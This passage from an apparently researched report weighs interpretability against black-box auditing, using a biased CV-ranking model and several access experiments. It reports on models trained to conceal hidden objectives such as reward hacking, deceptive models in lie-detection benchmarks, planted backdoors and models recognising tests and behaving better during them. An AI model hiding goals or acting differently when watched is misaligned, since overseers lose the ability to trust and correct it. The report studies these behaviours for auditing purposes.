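| Original model | 162 (5.4%) | 38 (3.8%) | 1.6 |
| Race direction removed | 153 (5.1%) | 47 (4.7%) | 0.4 |
| Random direction removed | 162 (5.4%) | 38 (3.8%) | 1.6 |
| Postcodes deleted from the CVs | 153 (5.1%) | 47 (4.7%) | 0.4 |

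Removing the direction closes three quarters of the gap, while removing a random direction has no effect. This is good evidence that something along the first direction affects the scores. An unchanged gap would have been harder to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places. The researcher can also try the reverse experiment, called activation patching, which inserts the part of a white applicant's activations that lies along **w** while the model processes a Black applicant's otherwise similar CV, and checks whether the score rises.

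A patching experiment can be misleading even when it succeeds. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which calls for interpretability papers to state their assumptions, describes an experiment in which patching the expected direction changed a model's behaviour as predicted. Patching a direction at right angles to it then produced the same change.

Next the researcher checks whether the effect holds under different conditions, such as other vacancies, reworded CVs or a probe trained on a different sample of applicants. An effect that appears for warehouse jobs but not for office jobs may still matter, but it isn't a general fact about the model.

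In the last row of the table, deleting postcodes works as well as removing the direction, so the direction may track where applicants live. The researcher could test this by comparing Black and white applicants from the same district. If they have similar values along **w**, the direction represents postcode, and the claim to have found the model's representation of race fails, even though the edit still works.

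### Testing the harm

An accountability researcher would begin with what happened to real applicants. The recruiter read 38 applications from Black applicants, but would have read 50 at the overall rate of 5%. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in 4 or 5 out of 100 applicant pools. The researcher would therefore want data from other vacancies before drawing a firm conclusion.

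The next test is construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* traces the idea of validity to psychometrics, the study of educational and intelligence tests. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces validity to three questions: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

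Those questions apply equally to the retailer and the internals researcher. The retailer claims that the score measures suitability for warehouse work, but if the model learned from past hiring decisions, the score may instead measure resemblance to people whom managers used to hire. For the researcher, a probe with 88% accuracy is evidence that activations contain information related to race, but it's poor evidence that the model discriminates.

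Then the researcher would ask who is affected. The averages in the table could hide a much larger gap for a smaller group, such as older Black women or people from one district. The harm also depends on what other jobs rejected applicants can get. If every warehouse in the area uses the same model, a low score could keep someone out of work for months.

Finally, the finding might be challenged before a regulator or a court, where the dispute would concern this retailer, this vacancy and the version of the model in use at the time. A mechanism found in the original open-weight model may be missing from the vendor's adapted version. US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence may consider whether the method has been tested, how often it produces errors and whether specialists generally accept it. An internals researcher who had run every test above could give a decent answer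 about testing, but probably not yet about error rates or general acceptance.

Discrimination law in many countries covers both worse treatment because of race and rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good reason. So the discovery that the direction tracks postcodes may barely weaken a legal case, even though it refutes the internals researcher's claim about race.

A single test also goes out of date. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law gives a mandate for rigorous, ongoing evaluation of AI. They draw on rules about procurement and performance measurement, so their argument would help more if the employer were a government agency.

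### When the two sets of tests disagree

Suppose a second retailer runs the same model on 150 applications, and its recruiter reads all of them without looking at the scores. The direction still lowers Black applicants' scores, and every test of the mechanism gives the same result as before, but nobody loses a chance at a job because of the scores. An auditor would find nothing to remedy at this retailer, although the vendor would have good reason to fix the model.

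A third retailer's job advertisement requires two years of unbroken employment, and the model applies that requirement as written. Fewer Black applicants meet it because a factory that employed many of them closed the year before. Removing or patching the race direction has no effect. The pass rates still differ, and a court could decide that warehouse work doesn't justify the requirement. The accountability finding is strong in this case, even though the internals researcher has no race mechanism to report.

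The two sets of tests can also agree, and at the first retailer they mostly support each other. But neither researcher's results justify skipping the other's tests.

### Whether the explanation lies inside the model

The third retailer's case resembles an argument by Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that explanations of a model alone can miss the social causes of its outputs. They propose adding "socio-structural" explanations, which describe how institutions, norms and the distribution of resources contributed to a result.

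One of their examples is an invented hiring model for senior executives. It takes 0.1 off a candidate's score for each year of a career gap longer than six months. 40% of the women have such gaps, which average 2.5 years, and 10% of the men have them, with an average of one year. The average penalty is therefore 0.10 across all the women and 0.01 across all the men. A standard explanation of one woman's score might be that a rival had more years of leadership experience. It would leave out that women have more gaps because they do more of the childcare, and that 85% of the executives in the training data were men.

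Smart and Kasirzadeh's real-world example is an algorithm used in American hospitals, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it used the cost of past care as a measure of need. Because access to care was unequal, Black patients' care had cost about $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An explanation of the model would have correctly listed cost as an important feature. But cost didn't measure need, a failure of construct validity that nobody could have found by studying the algorithm alone.

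An internals researcher could reply that a social explanation is often too general. Unequal childcare affects the candidates of every employer, so it can't explain why one model penalises career gaps and another doesn't. Explaining that difference takes evidence about the models. A social explanation also needs to be tested. Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest some remedies that could double as tests, such as limiting how much continuous experience can add to a score. If the women's scores didn't recover, the social explanation would look incomplete. Smart and Kasirzadeh present their approach as an addition to model explanations, and acknowledge that it won't be useful in every case.

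Kästner and Crook take nearly the opposite view, arguing that people can anticipate what a system will do in untested situations only if they know its functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together. Testing everything is usually impossible, since even 30 yes-or-no facts about an applicant allow more than a billion combinations.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing wouldn't have predicted this. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images. A model that scans for weapons at an airport could have the same weakness.

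An auditor's best reply is that "only" is too strong. Results from a random sample of applicants support a forecast for next month's applicants, provided the pool doesn't change much. Knowledge of the mechanism is most useful when the pool does change, but that knowledge then has to be fairly complete, and researchers have seldom achieved that for a large model. Some untested situations also arise outside the network, and no study of activations could predict, for example, that the retailer will start reading only the top 50 applications.

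The definition of mechanistic interpretability contributes to this disagreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as producing explanations that are causal, falsifiable and "model-level". That definition excludes the retailer's hiring history, no matter how much of the gap it explains. The paper appeared at AIES, so at least some of that conference's audience has seen internals researchers explain their standard of proof.

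### Doubts about internals findings

Some of the sharpest criticism of probes comes from people who study them. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, found that probes meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead pick up features such as whether the sentence contains a negation. As in the race-and-postcode problem, a probe can be highly accurate even if its label is wrong.

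Lin and Liu complain that interpretability papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In the hiring case, one assumption is that removing **w** removes information about race and nothing else. They searched ten papers, including several of the field's best known, and found that none had a section listing such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for a further audit of 30 papers, but the coders for that audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't check the main text. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately, and don't claim that their counts represent the field.

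Other recent reviews reach similar conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) found that roughly half of the claims it examined could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. It attributes this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None met all three standards. Probing was rated reproducible and got a "maybe" on the other two.

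Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the broadest attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking individual molecules. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of what a huge model does, including the unusual cases in which safety failures often occur.

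They also point to a decade of disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern didn't hold when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a particular task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features, were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

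*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers arguments of this kind, though it doesn't name this essay. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed them and can inspect every part of them, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. Potts also lists practical gains. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better versions of another type of language model.

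On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and no study of its circuits is publicly known to have helped fix it. Potts had no safety success story to offer and, if responsible for judging a model's risks, would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term. Potts also suggests that the field "diversify away from AI safety" and analyse things that people care about. Discrimination in hiring would be a good topic.

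The critique is weaker against the race direction than against a detailed circuit diagram. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explanations built from neurons and circuits. They favour representation engineering, an approach they have worked on themselves, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Removing **w** is an example of this approach, and it may fix a problem without explaining how the rest of the model works, which might be enough for the retailer.

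As of late 2026, researchers have more tools but haven't settled the dispute. Barez and colleagues report that when a model has a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, simple probes can detect when it is about to act on it, separating inputs that trigger the behaviour from those that don't almost perfectly. They think this works because detection doesn't require a causal claim. They are less confident that current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

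The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, estimates how a model's current activations will influence what it later writes. It also gives researchers directions in the model's activation space that they can use to intervene. But it works one word or word fragment at a time, and mostly in the middle layers.

Activation verbalisers might appeal more to accountability researchers. These are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. An auditor could ask one whether the hiring model's activations encode an applicant's race. Barez and colleagues warn that verbalisers often take shortcuts, such as reconstructing the original input and reasoning from that. The auditor might then get a plausible answer that describes the CV rather than how the hiring model used it.

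### Where the standards already overlap

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for themes in the 163 ethics and safety papers that discussed or integrated the other field's concerns. Here too, ethics stands in for accountability research and safety for research on model internals. The most common theme was that safety claims must be backed by evidence. It appeared in about three quarters of the papers on each side (53 of 71 from ethics and 70 of 92 from safety). A language model coded the papers and nobody independently checked its coding, so the exact shares are uncertain. The most frequent topic within the theme was evaluation and benchmarking, so the two sides agree mostly about tests in general. The theme was also most common in papers that combined the two fields' concerns without debating them.

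Researchers from both sides have also written about the problem together. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues warn in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that common benchmarks have validity problems. The group includes academics and staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. From the safety side, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself, and Smart and Kasirzadeh would presumably agree.

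This matters more now that some AI companies have promised outsiders greater access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. Even with the vendor's weights, the team studying the hiring model would need a claim specific enough to be proven false and a comparison with simpler remedies. Experiments can measure how much an auditor gains from extra access, but only if the auditor has decided what would count as a finding.

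### A shared reporting standard

Researchers could write a short shared standard now if it covered only what a report must disclose and set no pass mark. Much of the text already exists. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. Barez and colleagues want researchers to define the behaviour they are studying, choose baselines in advance and report failures. Stanford HAI's three questions would add an explanation of how the test relates to the claimed harm.

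| Entry | What the team would write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing one direction at one layer cuts the gap in pass rates from 1.6 to 0.4 per 100 |
| Model | The vendor's adapted version, as used on the date of the ranking |
| People | 4,000 applicants for one vacancy, with race as they reported it |
| Comparisons | Removing random directions, deleting postcodes |
| Doubtful assumption | The direction carries information about race and nothing else |
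| Not tested | Other vacancies, smaller groups, the recruiter's final choices |

An engineer and a discrimination lawyer could both use this table and see which of their questions it leaves open. It would work better for a model that scores each applicant than for an AI agent that acts over days. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, a workshop report by Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), says that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to such agents.

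Several bodies could write the rules, though each has a drawback. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICML and similar conferences to add their rules to the checklists that authors already complete. That would reach internals researchers but few auditors. The US standards agency NIST is closer to regulators. According to Future Ethics, its report AI 800-3 favours disclosing the statistical assumptions behind evaluations, but the report deals with benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, largely covers tests of what models can do and leaves out how to build an evaluation.

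The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has written a standard for independent evaluations. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), it also asks evaluators working inside AI companies to be open about their methods, findings and access. But its own independence is in dispute. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's standard overlooks evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending offers from them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a wider version of the problem, in which the companies selling AI also help design the evaluations that governments may rely on.

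A dozen or so reviewers from FAccT and the interpretability workshops should probably write the first draft, since they already judge such claims and could try the form on real submissions. NIST or a similar body could adapt it for regulators later. Neither group should decide how large a gap in pass rates is acceptable. Barez and colleagues admit that numerical thresholds for interpretability may lack a theoretical basis, and legislators and courts should set the threshold for discrimination.

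## Experiments on what access to a model's internals adds to an audit

A shared reporting form would matter less if auditors seldom needed to look inside a model. Several recent experiments provide evidence on whether they do by comparing the results of auditors who had different amounts of access to the same system.

### Two positions on access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every input, so they must guess which ones matter and can miss failures that appear only on unusual inputs. An auditor who can see gradients can search for such inputs directly. One who can fine-tune the model can also look for harmful abilities that it has but doesn't normally show. A developer who knows what the tests will be can correct the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

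By contrast, Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. It gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the trained model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model shows how the system will behave. For this reason, they make black-box access the minimum. Whether an auditor needs more depends, in their view, on the claim being tested.

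They do this by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor expresses the rule as a number, such as a maximum gap between two groups, decides whether to presume that the system complies, and sets a tolerable rate of false accusations. The auditor then asks whether the available evidence could overturn the presumption. If it couldn't, the auditor needs more evidence or more access.

The auditor's presumption also changes what companies want to disclose. An employer presumed to be compliant benefits from releasing as little data as possible, while one presumed to be in violation has a reason to provide evidence.

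Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's law on hiring audits. The law is about outcomes, which an auditor can measure from selection rates, so they see no clear need for more than black-box access. But they find a flaw in the city's rules, which require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". If a tool is fair, a test whose null hypothesis is fairness should not give a significant result, however much data the employer supplies. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box audits can't reveal what a developer intended and may not help people harmed by the system get redress.

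### Why outputs can be enough for a fairness gap

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between a system's approval rates for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10.

An auditor who can only submit applications sees a sample of the model's decisions, so chance will make the estimate too high or too low. The standard error measures the typical size of that mistake. With *n* applications from each group, it is

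√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n* + 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 0.7 / √*n*.

With 50 applications per group, the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the gap itself, so the sample could easily show no gap or one of 0.20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many applications. With 1,000 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the true gap is between 0.06 and 0.14.

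The formula uses the approval rates and the number of applications, but not the model's weights. The gap between the approval rates is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs can measure it without knowing how the model produced them.

Auditing the hiring model would take more queries because its gap between white and Black applicants was only 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 CVs from each group, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and reducing it to 0.4 would take roughly 5,500 per group. These figures treat the CVs as independent, which is only approximately true when the recruiter reads a fixed number. To measure this gap, an auditor would do better to ask the vendor for more queries rather than for the weights.

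Pass rates are harder to measure for small groups. If only 40 of the applicants are older Black women, the auditor can't get a precise pass rate for them from the real pool. The auditor could add made-up CVs, but would then have to show that they resemble real ones.

### Varying access, data and computing together

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) is the most systematic experiment on this question. It simulated auditors with different combinations of resources. Each auditor was a probe trained to carry out one audit task.

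Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and compute together. Access began with only the model's final answer, then added the raw score or probabilities behind it, and then the activations in the network's hidden layers, working backwards from the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts available, and compute was the size of the probe, measured by how many numbers it could adjust during training. They ran every combination 64 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

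One task was to estimate the demographic parity gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, networks that give a yes-or-no answer, on artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. They rewarded or penalised the gap during training to produce models with a wide range of gaps. Each probe then received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. As expected from the sampling formula, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more adjustable numbers. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but some of that benefit may be artificial, because the probe had to learn from examples how to compare two averages, which a human auditor already knows how to do.

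In another task, a dishonest developer receives one input from the auditor but returns the model's response to a different one. In the hiring case, the vendor might receive a woman's CV and return the model's score for a similar man's. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They chose substitutes that were close to the original input but got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

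They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

With yes-or-no answers alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle one almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard, so the probe can detect that those details don't match the input the auditor sent. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that includes probes trained on very few queries.

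The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the substitute was simply the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to lie close to the border between yes and no, so their raw scores were close to zero. A probe with access to those scores detected nearly every substitution.

### Detecting lies

For the remaining task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each transcript, the model first receives a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asks it whether a simple statement is true. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

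| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These figures are averages over the four models, for the largest probes. Across all amounts of data and probe sizes, the first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers.

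The comparison probably overstates how much access to internals helps. The probe received each reply only as a compressed count of its words and had no general knowledge. In one transcript, the model says that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city could detect that lie from the text alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

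The benefit also varied between models. With a small probe and 3,000 transcripts, full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text. A regulator that based an access requirement on tests of one model could require too much or too little access to another.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from the probes' training data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these settings, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject and states a harmful purpose, and the model picks an answer that it wouldn't give in a neutral conversation. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance there. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training data usually made results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

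The probes were much less reliable when a model lied by claiming not to know something than when it made a simple false statement that a reader could look up. This is a serious problem for the case for access, because the transcript alone can't show whether a model that claims not to know something is lying, so activations ought to be especially useful there.

### Searching for an unknown problem

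Goyal and colleagues chose in advance what each probe would detect, but investigators often start without knowing what is wrong with a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this situation in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective that involved getting high scores in training without doing what its developers intended. Teams of people then tried to discover the objective.

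*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model through an API.

The game is only limited evidence that access to weights helps an audit. Its result can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, which counts as outside-the-box access. Also, only one team worked without either, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

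Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per attempt.

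The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of the tools that used activations did as well. One of them pushed the activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The model's answers often described faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

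Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models that were easier to audit. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. In one easier case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent discover a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 through chat alone, but two of the prompting tools helped it do so 15 times.

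The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now fairly old model, so a stronger agent or an experienced person might get more from the same tools.

The best black-box tools also required more access than an ordinary chat window provides. They let the agent choose the first words of the model's reply, ask the model to write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside a conversation. An auditor might have to negotiate with a company for that access too.

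Two other experiments found little benefit from internals. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the auditor had to work out which of 141 tasks someone had sabotaged while fine-tuning a model. Comparing the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning worked no better than comparing its next-word probabilities. The internal signals ranked every sabotaged task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which an outsider is unlikely to have. The paper calls its main method black-box, although access to word probabilities is usually classed as grey-box.

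The other experiment is closer to accountability research because it concerns medical predictions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from stroke patients to predict death or dependency. They made 24 flawed copies, some of which underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for such flaws found all 24.

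Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the unaltered neural networks. Its mathematical descriptions of those networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. Querying also produced many minor or mistaken reports. Of the 1,089 reported problems that they could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, although most of these described real features of the model that were too small to count. These models had only 25 inputs, so an auditor could explore their behaviour much more thoroughly than that of a language model.

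### When outputs mislead

Almost all of these comparisons assume that the auditor sees the system's real outputs. A vendor that recognises an auditor's CVs could send them to a fairer model, and the auditor would then measure that model's gap, however many queries it sent. The experiment on falsified answers shows that a yes-or-no output does not protect the auditor from this sort of deception.

Goyal and colleagues ran their probes on activations that the developer supplied, without using the model's weights. An auditor with the weights could run each CV independently and compare the result with the vendor's answer. This would expose a substituted response, but only if the vendor had handed over the model it actually uses. To check that, the auditor would need deployment logs or other outside-the-box evidence.

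Even when a model's outputs are honest, an auditor who chooses the wrong test can misjudge the model. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) simulated decisions about loans, criminal cases, university admissions and medical questions. They first compared a language model's decisions for different groups in the usual way. They then neutralized or removed explicit mentions of the group, and found a direction in the model's activations that represented gender or race. They pushed the activations along that direction by different amounts to measure how strongly the decision depended on it.

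On loans, Llama 3.1's predictions of bad credit differed between women and men by less than one percentage point in the ordinary test and by five points in the internal test. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, predictions of criminal convictions differed by race by about 2.5 points in the ordinary test and 20 in the internal test. Both methods found little bias in most models on the admissions and medical tasks, so the internal test does not always find bias.

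The figure of 20 is not very stable. It fell to less than five when Cyberey and colleagues derived the race direction from a different set of texts, partly because the new direction came from another layer. The test measures what the model would do if its internal signal for race changed, so an accountability researcher would still have to show that real defendants receive different treatment.

But the black-box test was unstable too. In the original version, the defendants' dialect implied their race, and Saul-7B convicted Black defendants slightly more often. When the prompt stated race outright, the model convicted white defendants more often, by almost 15 points. An auditor who ran only one version could report bias against either group, depending on which version they chose.

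Cyberey and colleagues also found that black-box tests showed more gender bias when the inputs contained strong indirect clues to gender, which brought the results closer to those of the internal test. Internals research could therefore help auditors choose the next black-box test. If the hiring model responded strongly to the race direction, auditors would have good reason to test CVs that differ in postcode or school, even if changing the name had made no difference.

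### A partial case for working separately

The evidence suggests that access to weights or activations adds little to answering many accountability questions. An auditor can measure a selection rate or an error rate from enough outputs, and needs evidence from outside the model to find out whether a retailer told applicants about the software. Researchers who work on such questions lose little by not co-authoring papers with people who study activations. Some of the separation between the two fields may therefore be a reasonable division of labour.

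None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, because researchers were not asked why they work separately. Auditors may also have chosen questions they could answer from outputs because companies gave them access only to outputs. In that case, restricted access would partly explain the division of labour, and auditors with more access might ask different questions.

The results for fairness gaps are the most likely to hold for larger systems. Goyal and colleagues used tiny artificial classifiers, but the sampling formula is the same for a network with five inputs as for one with billions of weights. Their result on falsified answers may not carry over as easily, because a large language model gives both the developer and the auditor many more options. They also didn't test gradients or fine-tuning, which are central to Casper and colleagues' argument.

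Measuring a gap is also only part of an audit. An auditor can see from the outputs that the hiring model passes fewer Black applicants, but the vendor still has to decide what to change. Internals research is more likely to help with that decision, if its findings hold up on new data.

Goyal and colleagues propose that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. For example, if the hiring vendor refused to share activations, a regulator measuring the pass-rate gap could accept 5,500 queries per group instead. It should not accept that substitute if it suspected the vendor of falsifying the answers.

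## Who has been given access to the models

An auditor who suspects a vendor of falsifying a model's answers has to check the model itself, which only the holder of the weights can allow. For the strongest models, that is usually the company that trained them. Over the past year, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outside groups work inside their offices. The tasks they have announced for these groups mostly concern whether AI systems behave as intended and whether anyone would notice if they didn't, and none concern discrimination.

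### Why companies keep the weights

A model's weights are a file, so anyone who copies that file gets the whole model without paying to train it. The company can't take the copy back. A thief could fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then use it to plan cyberattacks.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without having its weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Evaluators who study a model's safety filters also learn how to get round them, and those who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that precautions from other industries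 can probably manage the risk.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, too, may need to keep their test questions private, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details of how companies build and protect their models should stay confidential. They see this as a reason to have independent auditors, who can examine that material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

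### Open-weight models and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Nobody needs permission to study an open-weight model, but the largest ones are hard to run. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least ten 80-gigabyte chips, which is more than many university groups can spare.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models running on shared servers. The US National Science Foundation funded it with a $9 million grant, and a team at Northeastern University leads it. A researcher writes an experiment using NNsight, a free software library, and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on the model and returns the numbers the researcher asked for. NDIF mainly serves academics who study model internals.

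The team studying the hiring model could use NDIF to record activations from the original open-weight model on its 4,000 CVs. If the chosen layer produces 16,000 numbers and the team keeps one set per CV, it would download about 130 megabytes. It could then train its probe on an ordinary laptop and send back the direction **w** for NDIF to remove. But it would need a lawful basis for sending applicants' CVs to someone else's computers.

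NDIF can't run closed models because it has to load the weights onto its own servers. A company that wanted to keep its weights private would have to build a similar service on its own machines.

### Access levels and the law

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe an evaluator's access in terms of the model, information about the model, and time. They define three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to a phrase in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

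| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the EU Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A release that is much more capable than the last |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

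Charnock and colleagues' grey-box category, AL2, can include limited access to activations, so the team might be able to train its probe at that level. The team would need AL3 to use gradients or fine-tune the model. The length of access also varies widely. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Charnock and colleagues' longest category is more than 20 working days.

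The levels are less useful for accountability research because each one pairs deeper access to the model with more information about it. An auditor measuring a gap in pass rates may want only black-box access but comprehensive information about the model's training data and use, a combination that none of the three levels describes. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a regulator who used them for other audits would have to separate access from information again.

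The Code is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code uses the three phrases in the table to explain "appropriate" but doesn't specify what an evaluator should get in each case. Charnock and colleagues interpreted the phrases as matching AL1 to AL3.

These commitments cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most powerful ones. A vendor that adapts a small open-weight model to rank CVs would normally fall outside them. The commitments bind the company but don't give any particular researcher a right to demand access. The AI Act separately allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help.

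Evaluators want the Commission to be more specific. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, notes that the Code lists activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators. It argues that outsiders should get equivalent access by default, mainly because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. When Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for test recognition, the model's output mentioned suspecting a test 0.8% of the time, but its internals showed signs of unstated suspicion 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from such a rule. Still, the problem could affect accountability research too, if a hiring model recognised paired CVs as a fairness test and scored them more evenly than real ones.

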